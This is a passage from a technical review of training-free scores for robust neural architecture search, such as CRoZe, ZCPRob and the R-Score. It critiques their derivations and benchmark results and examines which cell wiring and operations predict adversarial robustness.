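Random weights hold no information about what cats or ships look like, so two untrained networks get different scores only because of their architectures and chance. The architecture matters before training because it affects how signals and gradients move through the layers. If each of 20 layers shrinks the gradient by 30%, less than 0.1% of it reaches the first layer, and the network will learn slowly whatever images it is trained on. Skip connections around the layers would let more of the gradient through.

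A score computed without training can estimate how easily a network will learn, or it can measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the image. Ease of learning is probably the better guide, since adversarial training is hard enough that some networks fail to learn at all. Sensitivity before training is less informative because adversarial training changes it so much. For a similar reason, AdvRush applies its curvature penalty only late in the search.

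### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one image changes a network's output for another. For a network *f* with a single output and weights θ, the kernel of two images is

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Each gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how that weight affects the output. The dot product is large when the same weights affect the outputs for both images in the same direction. With a squared loss and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on *x*′ changes the output for *x* by about −η*k*(*x*, *x*′)(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′).

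For *N* images, the kernel values form an *N* × *N* matrix whose eigenvalues are learning speeds. The part of the training error that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, where *t* is training time. The smallest eigenvalue therefore limits how fast the whole error falls:

$$\|y-f_t(x)\|^2\;\le\;e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}\,\|y-f_0(x)\|^2$$

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the untrained network and *f<sub>t</sub>* is the network at time *t*.

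Suppose two images each have a kernel value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other, which gives eigenvalues of 3 and 1. The eigenvalue of 1 governs the difference between the two outputs, so 14% of the original error in that difference remains at *t* = 2. If the images' kernel value with each other rises to 1.9, the eigenvalues become 3.9 and 0.1, and 82% of that error remains. The images are then nearly identical to the network, so it is slow to learn different outputs for them.

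The bound holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays constant during training. In a real network, the kernel changes as the weights change, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot fully explain how practical networks succeed.

Scores that use the kernel usually replace the smallest eigenvalue with a simpler quantity, which can change the ranking. Wu and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, this norm rises from 3.16 to 3.90 and the average entry rises from 1.5 to 1.95, while the smallest eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.1. Either quantity would therefore give a higher score to the network that is slower to learn to separate the images.

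### Scores designed for clean accuracy

Researchers had proposed many training-free scores for clean accuracy before anyone designed one for robustness. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether such scores also predict robust accuracy. They used 15 scores and the 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 networks that Jung and colleagues had attacked after standard training. The scores included:

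- jacov, which is high when the output responds in different ways to different images;
- nwot (also called NASWOT), which records which rectified linear units each image activates and favours networks in which these patterns differ;
- snip, which estimates how much the loss would change if the network lost individual weights;
- synflow, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along the network and uses no images;
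- the number of parameters.

Lukasik and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the scores. They evaluated it with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The last column shows the results using only the full model's most important score.

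| Accuracy predicted | *R*² with all 15 scores | *R*² with one score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 (jacov) |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 (snip) |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 (jacov) |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.00 (jacov) |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 (snip) |

A single score predicts clean accuracy fairly well, but not accuracy under PGD. A random forest with only one input easily fits noise, so the negative value does not mean that jacov is unrelated to PGD accuracy. The pattern also varies between datasets, and on ImageNet16-120 jacov alone reached 0.58 for PGD and 0.64 for APGD.

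No single score is essential to the combined model. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important one, *R*² for clean and PGD accuracy together fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. Fitting the combined model still required training and attacking more than 5,000 networks, 80% of the total.

For a search that will end in adversarial training, the top row of the table is the most relevant, because clean accuracy after standard training predicts final robustness much better than PGD accuracy does. A score that predicts clean accuracy should therefore also help find robust cells in NAS-Bench-201. The low values for PGD matter less, because such a search does not need to predict that PGD accuracy.

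### CRoZe

*Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (Ha, Kim and Hwang, 2023) argues that scores for clean accuracy can reward the wrong property when the goal is robustness. NASWOT, for example, favours networks that respond differently to different inputs, but a robust network should respond in the same way to an image and a slightly perturbed copy. The paper proposes CRoZe, which scores an untrained network by how consistently it treats clean and perturbed images.

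CRoZe works on one batch of images, in five steps:

1. Give the network random weights θ. Make a second copy and change the weights in each layer *m* in the direction that raises the loss, by a fixed fraction β of their size: θ<sup>r</sup><sub>*m*</sub> = θ<sub>*m*</sub> + β‖θ<sub>*m*</sub>‖*g<sub>m</sub>*/‖*g<sub>m</sub>*‖, where *g<sub>m</sub>* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights.
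2. Perturb the images with FGSM, using the gradients of the second copy.
3. Pass the clean images through the original network and the perturbed images through the copy. Record the features *z<sub>m</sub>* and *z*<sup>r</sup><sub>*m*</sub> after every layer.
4. Compute the gradients *g<sub>m</sub>* and *g*<sup>r</sup><sub>*m*</sub> of the two losses with respect to the weights.
5. Update each network once with its own gradient, which gives new weights θ<sub>1,*m*</sub> and θ<sup>r</sup><sub>1,*m*</sub>.

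The score compares each pair by its cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

$$\text{CRoZe}=\sum_m\big(1+\cos(z_m,z^r_m)\big)\big(1+\cos(\theta_{1,m},\theta^r_{1,m})\big)\,\big|\cos(g_m,g^r_m)\big|$$

A layer whose features, weights and gradients have cosines of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.6 contributes 1.9 × 1.99 × 0.6 = 2.27. If the feature cosine falls to 0.5 and the gradient cosine to 0.3, the contribution drops to 0.90. The gradient term reflects the idea that clean and perturbed images should move the weights in the same direction, so that a network can learn both tasks at once.

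The formula has several weaknesses. Every term is positive or zero, so a network with more layers tends to score higher even if its layers are no more consistent. The absolute value scores opposite gradients as highly as matching ones, although opposite gradients mean that learning from clean images makes the network worse on perturbed ones. The weight term probably adds little, because the copy starts close to the original. If β were 0.1 and the change were at right angles to the weights, the cosine would be 0.995 before the update. A network whose features ignored the image would have perfect feature consistency, a problem the FSP distance shares.

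Ha and colleagues tested CRoZe on adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and three kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.458 |
| Number of parameters | 0.678 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| synflow | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.383 |
| Operations per image | 0.670 | 0.418 | 0.365 |
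| Size of the loss gradient | 0.659 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| NASWOT | 0.600 | 0.381 | 0.280 |

CRoZe ranks the networks best in all three columns, but its lead over counting parameters is only 0.07 for PGD and 0.08 for AutoAttack. It also predicts clean accuracy much better than robust accuracy, although Ha and colleagues designed it for robustness. Under two other attacks in their test, its correlation was below 0.25.

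These networks must differ from the ones in NAS-RobBench-201, where clean and PGD accuracy have a Spearman correlation of 0.985. If the two rankings agreed that closely here, a score whose correlation with clean accuracy is 0.723 would have a correlation of at least 0.59 with PGD accuracy. The difference could come from the choice of networks or the training recipe.

### Kernels computed on attacked images

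Wu and colleagues extended the theory of the kernel to adversarial training and derived an upper bound on a network's error under attack. Under pure adversarial training, the bound depends on the kernel of images that the attacker has perturbed twice, with the second attack starting from the result of the first. The bound is tighter when this kernel's smallest eigenvalue is larger. When training mixes clean and attacked images, the bound also depends on the kernel of images attacked once.

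They compared the theory with NAS-RobBench-201. For each cell, they computed the Frobenius norm of the kernel for clean, attacked and twice-attacked images, using attack budgets of 3/255 and 8/255. The norms for attacked images correlated more strongly with accuracy after adversarial training than the norm for clean images did. Kernels made with FGSM generally gave stronger correlations than those made with PGD, and they need less computation.

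The result makes sense because adversarial training uses attacked images, so the kernel computed on those images describes the problem the network will be trained to solve. It also suggests that avoiding attacks when computing a score is not worth much effort. FGSM adds only one forward-backward pass over a small batch of images, which is little computation when the score already needs a separate gradient for each image.

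### A score without adversarial examples

Feng and colleagues took the opposite approach and designed a score, which later work calls ZCPRob, that does not attack any images. They begin with the kernel bound and replace each clean image *x* with an attacked version *x̂*:

$$\|y-f_t(\hat x)\|^2\;\le\;e^{-\hat\lambda_{\min}t}\,\|y-f_0(\hat x)\|^2$$

Here λ̂<sub>min</sub> is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel for attacked images. The right-hand side is low if the untrained network has a low loss on attacked images and will learn them quickly, so it would be a reasonable score. Computing it requires attacks, and Feng and colleagues therefore make two substitutions. They replace the initial loss on attacked images with the curvature estimate from AdvRush, and they replace −λ̂<sub>min</sub> with +λ<sub>min</sub>, the smallest eigenvalue of the clean kernel with the opposite sign. A minus sign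 in front makes higher scores better:

$$R=-\,e^{\,t\bar k}\;\left\|\frac{\nabla_xL(x+hz^*)-\nabla_xL(x)}{h}\right\|$$

The average of all the entries in the clean kernel, *k̄*, stands in for λ<sub>min</sub>. Feng and colleagues compute it from 25 images, using 50 weights from each of 11 layers. They set *t* to 5 million and *h* to 50.

#### The reversed sign

The derivation depends on λ̂<sub>min</sub> being low when λ<sub>min</sub> is high, but there is reason to doubt this. As the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, the attacked images become the clean images and the two kernels become identical, so λ̂<sub>min</sub> approaches λ<sub>min</sub>. For small budgets, the two eigenvalues must therefore rise and fall together. The relationship could weaken at larger budgets, but nothing in the theory makes it reverse.

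Feng and colleagues offer a proof in their appendix. From the two bounds they obtain λ<sub>min</sub> + λ̂<sub>min</sub> ≥ *B*, where *B* depends on the losses before and after training. They then add a margin ξ to turn the inequality into an equation:

$$\hat\lambda_{\min}=-\lambda_{\min}+B+\xi$$

Feng and colleagues conclude from the minus sign that the two eigenvalues are negatively correlated. This doesn't follow, because ξ is λ<sub>min</sub> + λ̂<sub>min</sub> − *B*, which makes the equation true for any two numbers. Suppose *B* is 0.3 for two networks. One has λ<sub>min</sub> = 1 and λ̂<sub>min</sub> = 0.8, so ξ is 1.5. The other has λ<sub>min</sub> = 2 and λ̂<sub>min</sub> = 1.6, so ξ is 3.3. Both networks satisfy the equation, and both values of ξ are within the paper's upper limit, yet λ̂<sub>min</sub> doubles when λ<sub>min</sub> doubles.

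The reversal therefore rests on Feng and colleagues' observation that *k̄* was negatively correlated with robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks. They explain this by a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Such a conflict is not general, because the rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree almost completely in NAS-RobBench-201. It could still exist in the DARTS space if most networks there are good enough that only the differences among strong networks matter.

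After the substitution, the score is no longer a bound on the adversarial loss. The original factor, e<sup>−λ̂*t*</sup>, shrinks as training continues, whereas its replacement, e<sup>*tk̄*</sup>, grows.

#### The other substitutions

The average *k̄* measures the size of the average gradient in each layer, because the average of all the dot products between a set of vectors equals the squared length of their average. ZCPRob therefore penalises networks whose outputs react strongly and consistently to changes in the weights. As the two-image example showed, *k̄* does not estimate the smallest eigenvalue.

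Replacing the initial adversarial loss with curvature requires the gradient of the loss to point almost exactly along the most curved direction. Feng and colleagues support this assumption with measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. Both values come from networks with some prior training, while ZCPRob measures curvature at random weights.

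The setting *h* = 50 also makes the result hard to interpret as curvature. It shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 50/√3,072 = 0.90. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly the full range and over 30 times the shift AdvRush uses. The shifted image *x* + *hz*\* is, in effect, an FGSM example with a very large perturbation budget, so the claim that ZCPRob needs no adversarial examples is true only in a narrow sense.

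### How well ZCPRob ranks networks

A score can be useful even if its derivation is flawed. Feng and colleagues first tested ZCPRob on the standard-trained networks of Jung and colleagues. At a perturbation budget of 0.1/255, Kendall's tau between the score and accuracy under attack was 0.38 for all four attacks. With stronger attacks, it rose to 0.47 for FGSM, fell for PGD and was close to zero for APGD and Square Attack. A budget of 0.1/255 barely changes an image, so the tau of 0.38 mainly shows that ZCPRob predicts clean accuracy.

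Because standard-trained networks have almost no accuracy left under stronger attacks, Feng and colleagues built Tiny-RobustBench, a dataset of 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS space. They trained each one with PGD-7 for 105 epochs at a budget of 8/255. On these networks, they measured the following values of tau:

| Score | Kendall's tau with robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ZCPRob | 0.33 |
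| synflow | 0.23 |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.15 |
| snip | 0.15 |
| grasp | 0.10 |
| fisher | −0.01 |
| jacov | −0.14 |
| Average kernel entry (MGM) | −0.29 |

Grasp and fisher are two more scores that earlier work used to decide which parts of a network to remove. This comparison does not include CRoZe or the number of parameters, the two best scores in the test by Ha and colleagues.

ZCPRob's tau of 0.33 means that it puts (1 + 0.33)/2 = 66.5% of the 24,753 pairs formed by the 223 networks in the right order. Synflow gets 61.5% right, and random ordering would get 50% on average.

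With 223 networks, the sampling error of tau is about 0.045. ZCPRob is clearly better than chance, but its lead of 0.10 over synflow is less certain.

How useful this ranking is for a search depends on how many candidates the search can score. If the scores and the true accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, a tau of 0.33 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.50. The highest-scoring of 1,000 networks would then be about 1.6 standard deviations more robust than the average one. Adversarially training 11 random networks and keeping the best would give the same expected result. Scoring the 1,000 networks thus replaces about 11 full training runs, which is a large saving for a search that takes less than half an hour.

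#### Which part of the score does the work

Most of the ranking ability may come from the size of the gradients alone. Reversing a score changes only the sign of its tau, so ranking the networks from the smallest *k̄* to the largest gives a tau of 0.29. The full formula's tau is 0.04 higher, which is within the sampling error. Feng and colleagues show that the two scores choose different networks. After adversarial training, the network with the lowest *k̄* reached 49.07% accuracy under PGD-20 and the one ZCPRob chose reached 52.00%, but this compares only two networks.

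Tau stayed at 0.33 as *h* varied from 0.5 to 5,000. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that the curvature factor has little influence. A useful measure of curvature should change when the second gradient comes from an image far outside the range of real images instead of a nearby one.

With *t* = 5 million, a difference of one millionth in *k̄* multiplies the score by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Tau stayed between 0.29 and 0.34 as *t* varied from 50,000 to 50 million, and fell to 0.26 at 500 million.

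### Search cost and results

Feng and colleagues used the score to search the DARTS space. They sampled 1,000 random architectures, scored them all and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. For comparison, they adversarially trained a supernet for the same space, used its shared weights to evaluate random architectures, and trained the best one from random weights.

| | Supernet | ZCPRob |
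|---|---|---|
| Supernet training (GPU-days) | 6.3 | 0 |
| Search (GPU-days) | 2.2 | 0.017 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.34% | 83.67% |
| PGD-20 accuracy | 50.79% | 52.00% |
| Harmonic robustness score | 63.40 | 64.14 |

ZCPRob reduced the total from 8.5 GPU-days to 0.017, a factor of 500, and its network was 1.2 points more robust. The saving is beyond doubt, but the accuracy difference is less reliable because each column describes a single network. A randomly chosen architecture would have been a useful third column. A second ZCPRob search found a similar network, and the two averaged 82.90% clean accuracy and 51.98% under PGD-20. The 52.75% that Feng and colleagues use in their main comparison with other methods comes from a better run.

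NASWOT and NASI are two more scores for clean accuracy. NASWOT averaged 51.53% accuracy under PGD-20, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points across runs, and NASI, which uses the neural tangent kernel, averaged 50.07%. ZCPRob's lead over NASWOT is smaller than that standard deviation.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the score could detect a bad operation. They added noise to the 3×3 separable convolution, which the search normally selects often, and repeated the search three times. The operation appeared much less often in the chosen networks. This shows that the score does not depend only on an operation's name or size, but a noisy convolution is much easier to detect than one that is slightly less robust than another. Feng and colleagues admit that ZCPRob can overrate networks without skip connections, because it does not account for how hard they are to train.

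#### Transfer to other datasets

Feng and colleagues retrained the network they had found on CIFAR-10 on two other datasets:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 92.06% | 88.73% | 69.51% |
| SVHN | P-DARTS | 95.10% | 93.01% | 89.58% |
| SVHN | ZCPRob | 95.79% | 95.14% | 91.64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 36.26% | 16.08% | 13.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | P-DARTS | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
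| Tiny-ImageNet | ZCPRob | 53.92% | 32.81% | 15.72% |

The network does well on SVHN, but on Tiny-ImageNet its accuracy under PGD-20 is seven points lower than that of P-DARTS, whose search had no robustness term. Its accuracy is 17 points lower under PGD-20 than under FGSM, compared with a drop of less than two points for P-DARTS. The ARNAS network had the same problem on this dataset, so FGSM results alone would have been misleading for both networks.

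Results on other datasets were better. On CIFAR-100, the network reached 32.10% under PGD-20, compared with 29.11% for P-DARTS. On ImageNet, after 30 epochs of fast adversarial training, it reached 11.96%, compared with 9.67% for the CRoZe network.

Feng and colleagues argue that the score should find architectures that transfer because its formula does not specify particular images or weights. But each score is computed from a particular batch and set of random weights, so although the formula can be applied to any dataset, it may rank architectures differently on each one.

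### The R-Score

*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another score for untrained networks, the R-Score. It combines a network's "linear activation capability", meant to capture its sensitivity to small local changes in the input, with the consistency of its features, meant to capture its overall stability. Feature consistency is also central to CRoZe, and both ideas are related to the Lipschitz constant that RACL limits.

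Yang and colleagues combine the score with an evolutionary search instead of random sampling. The population has 50 networks, and each of 20 generations adds 50 children. Selection groups similar networks and favours those that are small and, according to the score, robust. The search evaluates about 1,000 different networks in 0.02 GPU-days.

*TRNAS* reports 20 repeats of the R-Score search in the DARTS space, which show its reliability much better than one or two runs would. After adversarial training, the networks averaged 52.96% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Its comparison lists 52.63% for CRoZe and 52.75% for ZCPRob, each the best result from the method's original paper. The R-Score's average is higher than both, but by less than one standard deviation. It is about one point above ZCPRob's two-run average, although differences in training could explain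 some of that gap.

### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who did not design these methods have tested several of them on NAS-RobBench-201, but the designers of a rival score ran some of the tests and had a stake in the results. The last three rows of the table come from *TRNAS* and the others from Wu and colleagues. All accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Method | Designed to predict | PGD-20 accuracy of the cell found |
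|---|---|---|
| Best cell in the space | – | 48.2% |
| Random search using real PGD accuracies | – | 47.1% |
| KNAS | Clean accuracy | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | Clean accuracy | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | Clean accuracy | 47.1% |
| NASI | Clean accuracy | 37.9% |
| CRoZe | Robust accuracy | 42.7% |
| ZCPRob | Robust accuracy | 47.0% |
| R-Score | Robust accuracy | 48.1% |

The random search looked up the real accuracies of 150 adversarially trained cells in the dataset. Training those cells would have taken about 11.5 GPU-days. KNAS, EigenNAS and NASWOT found equally robust cells without training any, so even scores designed for clean accuracy can save a great deal of computation in this space. NASI also uses the kernel but did much worse, so a score based on kernel theory is not necessarily useful.

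KNAS favours large kernels, which Wu and colleagues computed on attacked images, and ZCPRob penalises them, yet the two find almost equally good cells. ZCPRob's curvature factor may compensate for this difference, or so many cells may reach about 47% that very different scores can find one. Either way, this search space provides little evidence about which use of the kernel is correct.

The PGD accuracy of 42.7% given for CRoZe's cell is probably a mistake. *TRNAS* reports that the cell had an accuracy of 51.4% under FGSM at 8/255. Another method's cell had 51.3% under FGSM and 46.7% under PGD, and the two attacks rank the cells in this dataset almost identically. CRoZe's PGD figure is therefore about four points too low.

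The cell found with the R-Score matches the best cell on every measure. *TRNAS* states that the search needs only 130 evaluations "in the best-case scenario", 30 to remove poor operations and 100 to search among the remaining cells. A single best case is weak evidence of how often the search succeeds or how well the score ranks the other cells.

The tests also give different accuracies for the same method. Feng and colleagues measured 6.08% under PGD-20 for a CRoZe network on Tiny-ImageNet, while *TRNAS* reports 17.28%. This 11-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so the two studies must have used different networks or training recipes. *TRNAS* reports 18.48% for its own network, still below the 22.74% that Feng and colleagues report for P-DARTS.

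*TRNAS* also found that the older scores failed to distinguish some networks. CRoZe produced usable scores for 79.3% of the architectures and ZCPRob for 98.8%. Some networks with clearly different robust accuracies had the same ZCPRob score, close to −10<sup>100</sup>, which suggests that the exponential had become too large and the program had capped it.

#### What the search times mean

Feng and colleagues list 0.2 GPU-days for a CRoZe search and 0.017 for their own, and they attribute the difference to the adversarial examples that CRoZe needs. But *TRNAS* timed the scores on the same hardware and found CRoZe the fastest, at 2.04 seconds per network, compared with 2.42 for the R-Score and 4.66 for ZCPRob. The 0.2 GPU-days may reflect more candidates or slower hardware.

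These differences hardly matter. A search of 0.017 GPU-days takes about 24 minutes, less than the average adversarial training run in NAS-RobBench-201, and the final DARTS network takes much longer to train than one of those small cells. A faster score would save almost no time, but a more accurate ranking would improve the result.

A search could use some of the saved computation to train several high-scoring candidates instead of one. Under the same normal distribution, with a tau of 0.33, the highest-scoring network out of 1,000 is about 1.6 standard deviations above average in robustness. If the search adversarially trained the top 20 and kept the most robust, the expected result would rise to about 2.8 standard deviations. Random sampling would need about 250 training runs to match that. The calculation assumes that the score ranks strong candidates as well as the rest, which can't be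 checked from a tau measured over all 223 networks.

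## Wiring and operations in the networks found

Several of these searches also report what their best cells have in common. A designer could copy such a pattern without running a search, provided that it reflects real robustness and not just the way the search ranked its candidates. The rankings have very different bases:

| Source | Cells examined | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Best 10 of 6,466 | Accuracy under attack after full adversarial training |
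| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 random cells | PGD accuracy after three epochs of fine-tuning from shared weights |
| Ou and colleagues | 40 architectures from four searches | The search's own losses on clean and attacked images |
| Jung and colleagues | 408 cells with equal numbers of weights | Accuracy under attack after standard training |
| Feng and colleagues | Top 100 of 1,000 random cells | A training-free score |
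| *TRNAS* | Cells that its search selected | A training-free score |

Only Wu and colleagues rank by the robust accuracy that a search tries to maximise. The last two rows involve no trained networks. The score of Feng and colleagues had a Kendall's tau of 0.33 with measured robust accuracy. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, about one in six of the score's top 100 cells is less robust than the average random cell. A feature may be common among those 100 only because it raises the score.

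### Density

Guo and colleagues define the density of a RobNet cell as the number of operations it uses divided by the number it could use:

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i,j,k}\alpha_k^{(i,j)}}{|E|}$$

Here the α values are the binary numbers that describe a RobNet cell, two for each of its 14 edges, so |*E*| is 28.

For example, a cell with input nodes 1 and 2 and intermediate nodes 3 to 6 might have convolutions on the edges 1→3, 2→3, 2→4, 3→4, 4→5 and 5→6, and identity connections on 2→3, 2→5 and 1→6. It uses nine operations, so its density is 9/28 = 0.32. Adding an identity connection to each of the other 11 edges would raise the density to 0.71 without adding any weights. Instead adding a convolution to each of the eight edges that lack one would raise the density to 0.61 and increase the number of convolutions from six to 14.

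To find out what distinguishes robust cells, Guo and colleagues sorted their 1,000 random cells by robust accuracy and kept the best 300 and the worst 300. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart using a weighted sum of each cell's 28 numbers. It classified 98.7% of the 600 cells correctly. Almost all of its weights were positive, so nearly every operation made a cell more likely to belong to the robust group. Guo and colleagues also found a strong correlation between density and robust accuracy.

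The 98.7% accuracy was measured on the same cells the classifier was trained on. Overfitting probably explains little of it, because a classifier with 28 weights and a constant could not fit random labels on 600 cells nearly as well. Leaving out the middle 400 cells raises the accuracy more, since those are the hardest to classify.

The worst group may also contain many cells that barely work. If a random cell includes each operation with probability one half, its first intermediate node receives no input in 1 of 16 cases, and about 8% of cells have at least one intermediate node without input. That would be about 80 of the 1,000 cells, enough to fill a quarter of the worst group.

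Wu and colleagues' results after full adversarial training fit this explanation. In their check, losing one edge barely changed a cell's robust accuracy, while losing four lowered it by 16 points. Density seems to matter much more for avoiding bad cells than for choosing among good ones.

### Separating density from size

Denser cells usually contain more convolutions and therefore more weights. If random cells include convolutions and identity connections independently and with equal probability, the correlation between density and the number of convolutions is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Density would then correlate with robustness even if identity connections had no effect.

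The linear classifier provides some evidence that identity connections have an effect, because it gives each one its own weight. If almost all 28 weights are positive, most of the 14 weights for identity connections must be positive too, even though these connections add no parameters to the network. The effect would still be small if those weights were small. A more direct test would compare cells with the same convolutions but different numbers of identity connections.

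Another comparison suggests that adding parameters alone does little for robustness. Guo and colleagues enlarged RobNet-large from 6.89 to 33.42 million parameters by adding channels and cells, while keeping the wiring inside each cell the same. Accuracy under PGD-100 rose only from 49.24% to 50.26%. If dense cells are much more robust than sparse ones, their additional parameters are probably not the whole reason. Additional convolutions inside a cell can also lengthen the sequence of operations applied to an image.

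Guo and colleagues also point to DenseNet-121, which has many connections between layers and was more robust than a wide residual network five times its size. But the difference under PGD-100 was only 0.6 points, close to the sampling error of a single measurement. The two networks also differ in many ways besides how densely their layers are connected.

### Convolutions on direct edges

In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues limited the number of convolutions and varied their positions. They call an edge direct if it joins one node to the next, as 3→4 does, and a skip edge if it passes over a node, as 3→5 does. The cell has four direct edges and ten skip edges. In the example above, four of the six convolutions (67%) are on direct edges.

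Guo and colleagues sampled 100 cells for each of three budgets: fewer than 7 convolutions, 8 to 10, and more than 11. Under the small and medium budgets, cells with a larger share of their convolutions on direct edges were more robust. There was no clear trend under the large budget, where they suspect that dense wiring has the dominant effect.

A simpler explanation for the missing trend is that the share of convolutions on direct edges can vary less under the large budget. There are only ten skip edges, so a cell with 12 or more convolutions has to put at least two of them on direct edges. The share on direct edges can therefore vary only between 17% and 33%, compared with 0% to 67% in a cell with six convolutions. An effect of the same strength would be much harder to see in the narrower range.

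The experiment separates position from size fairly well. The number of convolutions still varies within each budget, but this should not create a false trend, because the expected share of convolutions on direct edges in random cells is 4/14 however many convolutions they have. The experiment does not separate density from size, because Guo and colleagues neither fixed nor deliberately varied the number of identity connections. Robust accuracy differed clearly between the three budgets, so moving convolutions to better positions did not generally make up for having fewer of them.

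Guo and colleagues turned both findings into rules for choosing the RobNets. They rejected cells with a density below 0.5 and cells whose "portion of direct convolutions" was 0.5 or less. This portion is probably the share of the four direct edges that carry a convolution, so a cell would need convolutions on at least three of them. If it were instead the share of all convolutions that are on direct edges, no cell with eight or more convolutions could pass. They compared the finished RobNets with hand-designed networks but not with fully trained sparse cells, so their final results do not test either rule.

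### Stacked convolutions

A cell with convolutions on direct edges applies them one after another. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in NAS-Bench-201, where they held the number of weights constant by selecting the 408 cells with two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all their attacks and perturbation budgets, ranged from 21% to 40% across these cells.

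None of the 20 most robust of these cells had a convolution on edge 2 or on edge 4, which leads straight from the cell's input to its output. None left edge 1 empty or used a skip connection there. Most had one convolution on edge 1 and another on edge 3 or 5, which both start where edge 1 ends, so the second convolution processed the output of the first. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions this way improves robustness.

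One reason is that convolutions are linear. If two 3×3 convolutions both process the cell's input and the cell adds their outputs, they can compute only what a single 3×3 convolution could, so half of the weights are redundant. Two stacked convolutions with a nonlinear function between them can compute much more, and each output value depends on a 5×5 area of the input instead of a 3×3 area. Stacking may therefore help with learning in general, not specifically with resisting attacks.

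These networks also had only standard training, and the average includes budgets as small as 0.1/255, where accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy. NAS-RobBench-201 contains the same 408 cells after adversarial training, so researchers could repeat the comparison with the accuracies that matter for a search.

The pattern may not carry over. Wu and colleagues compared the best cells in the two datasets and found that their operations differed notably. Jung and colleagues took the cell with the highest clean accuracy and replaced one operation at a time. Replacing the 3×3 convolution on edge 3 with average pooling made the cell more robust even though it reduced the number of weights, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images. After adversarial training, the best cells mostly use convolutions.

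### Operations in the most robust cells

Wu and colleagues listed the operation on each edge of the ten NAS-Bench-201 cells with the highest average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten cells are very similar. Most edges usually carry a 3×3 convolution, and the main exception is edge 4, which usually carries a skip connection. If Wu and colleagues number the edges as Jung and colleagues do, this connection takes the cell's input around all the convolutions to its output, which is the same basic design as a residual network such as ResNet-18.

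The best cells may favor 3×3 convolutions only because these have more weights than any other operation in this space. The number of weights cannot explain the skip connection on edge 4, since a 3×3 convolution there would add weights. This is the clearest evidence from full adversarial training that wiring matters apart from the number of weights. The evidence is still limited, because the ten cells are close variants of one design and their accuracies probably differ by less than the sampling error. A more informative test would take many different cells, replace the skip connection on edge 4 with a convolution, and look up the change in robust accuracy for each.

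The DARTS space has more operations, and they differ in size. Its separable convolution applies a *k*×*k* filter to each channel separately and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. For *C* channels, this takes *k*²*C* + *C*² weights. The separable operation does this twice in a row and the dilated operation only once. With 36 channels, and leaving out normalisation layers, the sizes are:

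| Operation | Weights | Area of input covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 dilated convolution | 1,620 | 5×5 |
| 5×5 dilated convolution | 2,196 | 9×9 |
| 3×3 separable convolution | 3,240 | 5×5 |
| 5×5 separable convolution | 4,392 | 9×9 |
| Pooling | 0 | 3×3 |
| Skip connection | 0 | 1×1 |

In this space, the best measured evidence comes from the 11 architectures of Mok and colleagues. The ones AdvRush found had far more separable convolutions and less pooling than those found with a loss on attacked images, and were clearly more robust after adversarial training. Both groups had the same average number of skip connections, so that number does not explain the difference.

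A network's parameter count roughly indicates how many separable convolutions it has, as long as the layout stays the same. The table gives results that Ou and colleagues report for five adversarially trained networks from the DARTS space, including the one found by RACL:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 2.0 | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 50.45% | 46.79% |
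| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 52.13% | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 52.76% | 49.28% |

Robust accuracy rises with size in every row under both attacks, but two results weaken this pattern. In Mok and colleagues' tests, RACL was less robust than P-DARTS. Feng and colleagues' best network, with only 3.4 million parameters, was about as robust as AdvRush. More weights seem to help within this range, but the choice and arrangement of operations can matter as much.

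### Learnable operations and pooling in the training-free scores

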